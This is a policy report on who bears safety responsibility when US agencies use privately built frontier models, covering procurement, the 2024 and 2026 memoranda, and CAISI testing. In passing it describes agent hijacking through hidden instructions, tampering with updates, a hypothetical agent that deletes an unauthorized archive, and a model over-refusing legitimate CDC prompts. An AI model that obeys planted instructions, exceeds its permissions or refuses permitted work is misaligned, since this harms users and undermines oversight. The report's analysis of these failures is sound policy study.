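# Who is responsible for safety when governments use privately built frontier AI models

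## How a private model reaches a government user, and what can go wrong

Governments now use frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, for work ranging from office administration to the analysis of foreign intelligence. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train and own these models and decide when to replace them. A government customer normally pays to use a model and has no part in training it. The practice has spread quickly in the United States. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* quotes an official of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that buys for US civilian departments, who counted more than 120 orders under one discount programme by May 2026. Those orders made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people across government.

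Several organizations stand between the company that trained the model and the government employee who uses it. Responsibility for preventing, testing for, paying for and explaining a failure in a government system can therefore fall to different organizations.

### From the developer to the employee

The fullest public description of how a private model reaches a government user comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic's Claude models reach the department and who can access them afterwards. Its technical account relies largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not rebut the declaration, and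 cited its account of testing in its own defence, so it deserves more weight than a company's word usually does. But it covers only one developer and one kind of deployment.

The developer, in this case Anthropic, trains the model and controls its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to follow human values and intentions, which is called alignment. On the commercial version, it also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Its usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model.

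Much of this does not apply to Claude Gov, the version for national security users, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. A monitor still scores the risk of prompts, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The usage policy therefore works only as a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and is unlikely to find out if a customer breaks it.

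Once Claude runs on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The company told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The deployed model does not change on its own, and to update it Anthropic must train a new model and deliver that in its place. Anthropic can therefore influence what the Pentagon runs only through the original training and the delivery of a replacement. Pentagon officials first argued in court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. They later raised a narrower concern, that a future version might arrive with something harmful built in.

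Government agencies often use a developer's model through a cloud host. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate, so the developer does not see the logs or customers' prompts and answers. A developer can still set conditions for access. Anthropic requires that prompts and outputs be open to human review for Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS does the reviewing, keeps the material for up to 30 days and does not pass it to Anthropic. Customers that reject this arrangement need an exemption to use those models. Both pages describe Bedrock in general, and AWS services can vary by region, so a government region may work differently.

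An integrator builds the model into a larger application. Scientific American reported that Claude reached classified systems this way in late 2024, through a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. An integrator or reseller can add its own standing instructions, further training, classifiers and filters, so the tool a government employee uses may behave quite differently from the developer's product.

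A government official must authorize the system to operate, usually with the help of FedRAMP, the federal programme that accredits the security of cloud services. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

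The agency can also stop using a model, though removing one that is built into other software takes longer. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, an order that the district court later held unlawful. GSA immediately suspended the company's models on USAi, its shared platform for trying out models, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Claude from the department's own systems and contracts.

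The employee at the end of the chain can rephrase a question and check or ignore the answer, but may have no way of telling which version of the model produced that answer or what the integrator added.

### How agencies buy

An ordinary civilian purchase goes through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk describes as a long-term, government-wide contract for buying commercial products from pre-approved vendors. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported that the three developers joined the schedule in 2025. An agency places its order under the schedule, often with a reseller. The company that signs the contract is the prime contractor, even if it did not train the model.

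On top of the schedule GSA negotiated a set of nearly free offers, under the name OneGov. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency, as GSA (2025) announced, and GSA (2025) secured Claude for all three branches of government, also for $1. (The 2025 coverage treats this as a price per agency; MeriTalk, in *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, gives it as $1 per user.) xAI asked 42 cents for 18 months of its Grok models and promised engineers to help install them, according to GSA. The stated purpose was to let agencies try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition, as GSA put it when the programme entered its next phase. In that phase OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their flat fees with discounts on tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. GSA's *Buy SI* (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence") carried these terms in late November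 2026:

| Developer | Price to agencies | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |
| OpenAI | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

Price matters for safety because customers usually influence a supplier through payment. An agency that has paid 42 cents has almost nothing to withhold when a model misbehaves, so its practical remedy is to stop using the model. Billing by use gives the agency more to withhold, but only if the contract ties payment to something besides the amount of use.

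GSA encourages agencies to test before they buy. It advises them to start with a small group of users and measure the results. In 2025 it launched USAi, which its announcement said would let staff explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports, based on GSA's budget documents, that 15 pilot agencies were using the platform, more were on a waiting list, and GSA would start charging for it in fiscal 2027. However, testing is only advised, and none of the offers on GSA's price list depends on a test result.

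The Pentagon has used a different kind of contract. By the end of July 2025 it had given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, The Decoder reported. Anthropic described its own as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". An other transaction is a contract outside the ordinary procurement rules, and the Department of Defense (2023) has confirmed that neither the general federal acquisition regulation nor the department's own supplement applies to one. The law on competition in contracting does not apply either. The Pentagon can use an other transaction for a prototype if it meets any one of several conditions listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, such as significant participation by a company that is not a traditional defense contractor. These agreements come with few standard clauses, so their safety terms depend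 mostly on what the negotiators write. The ordinary rules return if the Pentagon moves to a production contract, but it can award that contract without a new competition, so terms agreed for a trial may shape a lasting purchase.

Finally, when an integrator supplies the model, the developer may have no contract with the government. The Pentagon's platform partners, rather than the Pentagon itself, agreed to the usage policy for Claude Gov. The prime contractor can be responsible for a system whose underlying model it cannot inspect. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) warns that under GSA's recent rules, contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model, and may depend on that company to learn of changes and security incidents.

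### Civilian systems and national security systems

US law separates ordinary government computer systems from national security systems. The definition of the latter, as reproduced by NIST, the federal standards institute, covers systems whose use involves intelligence, military command, code-making and code-breaking, or weapons. It also covers systems that are critical to a military or intelligence mission or hold classified information. It excludes routine business such as payroll, finance and personnel management. Classification depends on how a system is used, wherever it is located, so an ordinary payroll assistant at the Pentagon is not a national security system.

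Many civilian rules do not apply to national security systems. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the White House budget office requires agencies to write truthfulness and political neutrality into new contracts for language models, but only encourages them to do so for national security systems. The same model can therefore be subject to a truthfulness requirement in a benefits office but not in an intelligence unit. But Congress has given the Pentagon a special power over national security systems, the supply-chain-risk designation, which lets it exclude a supplier through whom an adversary might sabotage them.

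The case for separate rules rests partly on the need for secrecy. An adversary would learn from a published test report where a targeting tool fails. But secrecy also means that courts, legislators and researchers can check much less of what happens on the national security side, where mistakes may also do the most harm.

### Five kinds of failure

One risk is that someone relies on a wrong output. Suppose a model summarizes a medical file for a claims officer and omits a diagnosis, and the officer denies the claim. The harm comes from both the model's omission and the officer's failure to check the summary. Anthropic objected to using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons largely because of this kind of error. It told the Pentagon that the model could not yet do the job reliably and that the consequences of a mistake were grave.

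A safeguard that protects the public in one setting can obstruct a legitimate user in another. In a mild example from 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the general commercial version, whose safeguards did not suit its work. Anthropic fixed the problem with its partners and the government, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

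Even when the model works as intended, an official may use it to break the law, for instance by spying on people without authority. The developer cannot catch this if it cannot see the prompts. Unlawful use can also be hard to distinguish from honest error. Anthropic warned that Claude, if used for domestic surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

*Manipulation by an adversary.* An outsider may hide instructions in a document that the model will read, or tamper with the model before delivery. The Pentagon's internal memorandum on Anthropic called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". The court accepted that many defense software suppliers could slip something unwanted into an update, but saw no reason to suspect Anthropic.

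An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a file system or a web browser, to carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. It can take actions that no one authorized. For example, an employee might ask an agent to remove duplicate records, and it might delete an archive it had no permission to touch. No one reviews the deletion before it happens, so the check that might have helped the claims officer is missing.

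### Four senses of responsibility

Being responsible for a failure can mean having to prevent it, test for it, pay for the damage or explain what happened. Prevention can involve training the model well, choosing the right version or limiting its permissions. Testing has to happen both before and during use. The explanation may be owed to a court, a legislature or the person harmed.

With Claude at the Pentagon, these duties are already divided. Anthropic trains the model, but the department deploys it and decides what it can access. The department and its cloud providers are responsible for testing. Responsibility for explaining the model's output may be the hardest to assign, because the government side can see the prompts, Anthropic knows how it trained the model, and a full account of a strange answer could need both. As for who pays for harm, AWS tells customers in *Amazon Bedrock abuse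 detection* that they are responsible for what they put into the service and for the content they generate with it. A host's terms bind its customer, but liability law determines what a citizen harmed by the system can recover.

### Alignment conditions and evaluation conditions

A government can use a purchase to influence these failures in two ways. An *alignment condition* is a term that depends on how the model is disposed to behave. An invented example:

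> The model shall act in an agency system only within the permissions the user has granted, and shall tell the user when those permissions prevent it from finishing a task.

An *evaluation condition* requires access for tests, or makes award, payment or continued use depend on their results. Another invented example:

> The contractor shall give the agency access to each new version 30 days before release. The agency may withhold payment until the version passes the agency's test for unauthorized actions.

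An agency that has only the first clause may learn of a breach only after the archive is gone. The second clause may let the agency find the fault earlier, depending on how good the test is. If that clause required only access, the agency could still buy a model that had failed. A usage policy is neither kind of condition, because it restricts the customer, not the model. Neither is an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's policy says.

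Testing can also happen without any condition in the contract. The Pentagon checks each new Claude model to help it decide whether to switch the model on. These checks are an evaluation condition only if the contract entitles the department to the tests or attaches a consequence to the results.

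## The 2024 national security memorandum and its testing provisions

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25). It divided the testing of frontier models among several federal agencies and ordered rules for national security agencies that used AI in serious decisions. The memorandum fulfilled a requirement of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as the law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Its replacement contains much less about testing models before release and more about what suppliers must not do.

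### Who tested what

Section 3.3 of the memorandum gave the central role to the AI Safety Institute, a model-testing centre at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The official text, from the Office of the Federal Register, made the institute the developers' main point of contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's public release. The government renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026.

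Biden's memorandum gave CAISI 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. This requirement was "subject to private sector cooperation". Developers did not have to provide their models, so CAISI could have complied by trying to arrange tests, even if none took place.

These tests were meant to find dangerous capabilities. CAISI was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or build and deploy other models with those abilities. Where appropriate, the voluntary tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. None of the tests measured how well a model did a particular government job, so a model could pass them all and still omit a diagnosis when it summarized a medical file.

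To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, and therefore dangerous, a tester may need classified facts that a private developer does not have. The memorandum therefore put the Energy Department in charge of testing models for nuclear risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, write automated evaluations and let human experts try to draw out dangerous answers. It had to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable. It had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

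The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects national security systems, was responsible for the classified cyber tests. Its AI Security Center was to measure how far a model, if misused, could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and CAISI were to draw up a plan for classified tests covering chemical and biological threats.

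| Tester | Main risks | First deadlines | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | Pursue tests of two models within 180 days | The developer, the national security adviser and other agencies; a yearly report to the President |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological | Seek to build the capability within 120 days; first evaluations within 180 days | CAISI, within 30 days of each test; a yearly assessment to the President |
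| NSA | Offensive cyber | Build the capability within 120 days | CAISI, within 30 days of each test |

It is unclear whether the Energy Department and NSA carried out these tests on schedule.

### What a bad result could stop

If CAISI or another agency concluded that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, CAISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. The developer decided what to do. Section 3.3 gave no official the power to delay or forbid a release and did not require anyone to publish the results. The Energy Department had to advise the President each year whether a problem needed "corrective action", including steps to protect nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That act might have given the government firmer grounds to intervene, but the memorandum itself provided only for recommendations.

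A bad result in CAISI's tests did not block a government purchase. Biden specifically excluded from CAISI's job the question of whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security work. The agency that wanted to use the model had to decide that, and it could run its own tests before buying. CAISI shared its findings with other agencies, so that agency might learn of them, but section 3.3 did not require it to act on them.

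### The framework for national security agencies

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the rules for those agencies. It applied wherever AI was part of a national security system. The White House budget office had separate rules for other federal uses.

The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate casualties before a strike if it had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. It could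 issue an intelligence report that rested solely on AI if it warned readers of this.

Agencies could put AI to high-impact uses if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics for military or police action. A separate policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, governed autonomous weapons.

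Before a high-impact use, an agency had to take several steps, including these:

- Assess the risks and benefits, and not use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.
- Test the system in a realistic setting, and not use it unless the test confirmed that it would work as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks enough.
- Obtain an evaluation, as far as practicable, from a reviewer who had not been directly involved in developing the system.
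- Train the operators, guard against overreliance and make clear which people were accountable for decisions.

The agency also had to keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

The testing rule was strict, but it applied to use and not to purchase. A footnote excluded from the framework any evaluation of a vendor done solely to decide whether to buy. The exclusion was sensible, since without it an agency could have needed a full risk assessment just to try out a product. But the framework therefore set no standard for those trials, and an agency could sign a contract for a model and only afterwards find that it was not allowed to use it.

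An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular application, but could not permit a prohibited use. The officer had to consult privacy, civil liberties or other relevant officials, and then find in writing that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or would seriously obstruct critical operations or national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers each year.

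The chief AI officer chaired a governance board of senior officials, kept a yearly inventory of high-impact uses and oversaw compliance. Separate officials responsible for privacy, civil liberties and safety received reports of misuse and told agency leaders about them. Almost everyone who had to answer for a failure therefore worked for the agency, even when a private company had trained the model.

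### What suppliers had to do

Neither document placed a direct duty on a developer to test a model, fix it or hand it over. The framework came closest in its rules on data. If an agency could not see a model's training data, as will usually be the case with a private frontier model, it had to get "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider. But this duty fell on the agency, so if the developer refused, the agency needed a contractual right to the information or had to do without the model.

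The White House also told agencies to hold "AI developers, operators, and users" accountable for their contributions to a system's decisions. This instruction appears in a passage about agency policies and "relevant personnel". It could cover a contractor's engineers who work on an agency system, but it probably doesn't make a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic accountable for its model.

The memorandum's procurement provisions might have led to real conditions on suppliers. Within 30 days, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to form a working group on buying AI. The group had until 22 May 2025 to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules. According to the Office of the Federal Register text, the aims of those changes included objective measures of safety and "appropriate checks to mitigate safety risks". But the council in charge of the purchasing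 rules only had to consider proposing amendments. Even if it had adopted them, they would not automatically have applied to the Pentagon's largest frontier AI agreements, which were "other transactions", a type of agreement outside those rules.

Biden also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop ways to warn each other when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks. This could have helped one agency avoid another's mistake. The instruction did not require the contractor to report the problem.

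The 2024 documents contained neither an alignment condition nor an evaluation condition, as defined earlier. The framework made an agency's use of a system depend on a test, but this was an internal rule that agencies applied to themselves. Agencies could have written matching terms into their contracts, but the documents did not require them to. A person harmed by an untested system could not sue under the documents, because both stated that they created no enforceable rights.

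### Was voluntary testing enough?

The best argument for voluntary testing is that the government needed the developers' help. The Biden administration acknowledged in the memorandum's opening section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), that recent advances had come mostly from outside government and that private companies held much of the expertise. A tester can learn more about a model if its engineers explain how to get the best performance out of it. A company has a reason to help as little as possible if it expects a bad result to block its product. It has less to lose when it expects only advice, and it gains access to classified tests that it could not build itself.

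The science of testing was also immature. The memorandum required both CAISI and the Energy Department to report every year on whether their methods were adequate, so officials evidently did not assume they were. Legally requiring models to pass unreliable tests could have held back a harmless model or given a dangerous one official approval. Also, a presidential memorandum directs federal agencies, whereas a general duty on private companies to submit their models would normally need an act of Congress.

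A voluntary system is weakest with the developers that most need testing. A company that suspects its new model is dangerous can decline the test, or offer the model too late for problems to be fixed. A company that takes part can ignore the advice. Because the government could keep the results private, outsiders might never find out that a company had done any of these things.

These objections are harder to answer when the government is the customer, because an agency does not need a new law to refuse to buy an untested model. Biden could have told national security agencies to require access for testing in their contracts while leaving public releases alone. Strict terms might have put some developers off, and the memorandum aimed partly to attract companies with little experience of government contracts. But the framework already required agencies to test high-impact systems before use,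 and a guaranteed right of access would have helped them do that.

### What remains in force

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI models (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). NSM-25 seems to have formally remained in force, since Trump did not rescind it until 5 June 2026. It is unclear how closely agencies followed it in the meantime, and all of its testing deadlines fell after the change of administration.

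The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very probably includes it, because Biden's memorandum had ordered the framework and set its minimum contents.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The text of NSM-25 gives little support to the claim about vendors, since one of its stated aims for procurement was access to a wide range of AI systems in a competitive market. The White House may have meant what happened in practice. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected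 that the new document paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

NSPM-11 has no equivalent of section 3.3 and is not addressed to the Commerce Department. CAISI's testing now rests on its voluntary agreements with developers and on other directives, including an executive order of June 2026. The Energy Department and NSA no longer have orders under NSM-25 to test models for nuclear and cyber dangers. The rescission does not forbid them to continue, and NSPM-11 directs both to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint exercises to find weaknesses in models. The documents do not show whether the two agencies still run the tests that Biden ordered.

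The new memorandum also has no list of high-impact uses and no minimum practices. Its prohibitions are fewer and broader. National security agencies must not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Trump left the details to later documents. A governance policy for national security systems and an update of Directive 3000.09 were due by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence were due to produce standard testing methods by 3 October. It is unclear whether officials have issued any of these documents. Some of the detail may also be in a classified annex.

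Departments have their own AI policies, which did not automatically lapse with NSM-25. The White House told agencies to revise theirs once the new guidance was out. In September 2026, DHS issued a revised directive that covers national security systems as well as its other uses of AI. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive keeps the department's testing requirements for AI acquisitions. But the chief AI officer can now waive any part of the directive, including its prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers never expire and need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. The 2024 framework limited waivers to one year and did not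 allow them for prohibited uses.

NSPM-11 places stricter requirements on suppliers than Biden's memorandum did. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts where such a company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements.

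Most of this concerns the supplier's conduct rather than the model's. The exception is a requirement that agencies assure themselves that AI systems are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a set of objectives. A contract that included this requirement would contain something close to an alignment condition, but would not specify the objectives. NSPM-11 does not tell agencies to put the requirement in their contracts, and it does not make payment or termination depend on a test.

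## The voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and the developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, can examine a private frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. Five developers have signed agreements to allow this: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre has published only a few of the results.

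### From two developers to five

The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, MeriTalk reports. This was two months before Biden's national security memorandum. Both companies agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. But the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing. The institute did publish accounts of some early work, and NIST lists two pre-deployment tests that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

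The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed the centre's purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He wanted people to have somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying "we're not going to regulate it". The centre also took on the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It therefore promotes the interests of the industry whose products it tests. There is no evidence that this has softened a result, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

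The centre's second name change appears to follow from an order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties, as listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are largely the same as in 2025.

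On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained how the terms had changed. NIST did not mention an agreement with Meta.

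### What the developers provide

CAISI gets access to models before the public does, and can assess them again after release. Some of the models it has tested were still unreleased in May 2026. Testing after release is useful because people find new ways to use a model, or to get around its safeguards, once it is widely available. But nothing in NIST's announcement suggests that CAISI tests models inside particular customers' systems.

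Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model may refuse to help someone break into a server even though it is able to. An evaluator who sees only the refusal learns little about what an attacker could do after getting around it, so removing the safeguards gives a better estimate of the worst case. But ordinary customers do not use these versions, and CAISI would need a separate test to find out how well the commercial safeguards work or whether they obstruct legitimate government work.

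The agreements also support testing in classified settings. CAISI says it leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so the classified work probably depends heavily on other agencies. Evaluators from those agencies may take part in tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to work on AI's national security risks.

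NIST's announcement omits many of the details needed to judge how much these promises are worth. It gives no minimum period of access before release. It does not specify whether a developer can withhold a particular model, must submit each major update, or can prevent CAISI from publishing a result. It also mentions no duty to fix problems. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides whether to make changes.

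### What a published evaluation measures

CAISI's most detailed recent publications are about Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. The publications show how the centre works, but not what it has found in unreleased American models.

In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware it had rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. It had also committed to the overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those that made the Chinese model look bad.

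Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
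| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from a method that educational testers developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

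p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It then converts ability into a score on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

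CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models only about two months old. The gap was widest on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks are not public. This is a good argument for independent tests, because a developer may choose flattering benchmarks and a model may have been trained on public questions. A buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated the model, but might still want it because it cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

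All nine benchmarks measure ability, not whether the model refuses dangerous requests, reports truthfully on its own work or stays within its permissions.

In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that this Chinese open-weight model matched GPT-5.2 in overall capability and Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. CAISI also tested the model's safeguards by trying to elicit harmful answers and by measuring its resistance to agent hijacking, in which an outsider's hidden instructions take control of a model carrying out a task. GLM-5.2 seemed potentially more robust against both than the other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST warned that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

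Agent hijacking is a real danger for a government office whose model reads documents from the public. But the office could not tell from a test of the model alone whether its own system was safe, because that also depends on what an integrator has added and what the office lets the model do. The same model could be fairly safe in a tool that only drafts letters but dangerous in one that can delete records. To find out, the office would need a test of the finished system with its real permissions and typical documents.

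Testing agents is also technically hard. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that if an evaluator checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, the agent can pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

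### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the new agreements, Trump signed an executive order that created a second route, centred on the NSA, for testing models before release. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only has to be consulted, through the director of NIST.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners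 might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers get a similar model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer much less. They also end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Trump ruled out reading these provisions as authorizing a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

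The order was still a marked change for an administration that had repealed many of Biden's AI rules. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) explains that the abandoned draft was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much government machinery it created for reviewing models before deployment.

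In early August officials presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources, including those in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though one source said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have limited access to it.

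Limiting employees' access during the review could matter a great deal, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before release. A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent accidents during those months. The limit would cover at most 30 days of that period.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some makers of American open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look government-approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to the secrecy, writing that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the framework itself, calling it a "de facto licensing regime" created behind closed doors.

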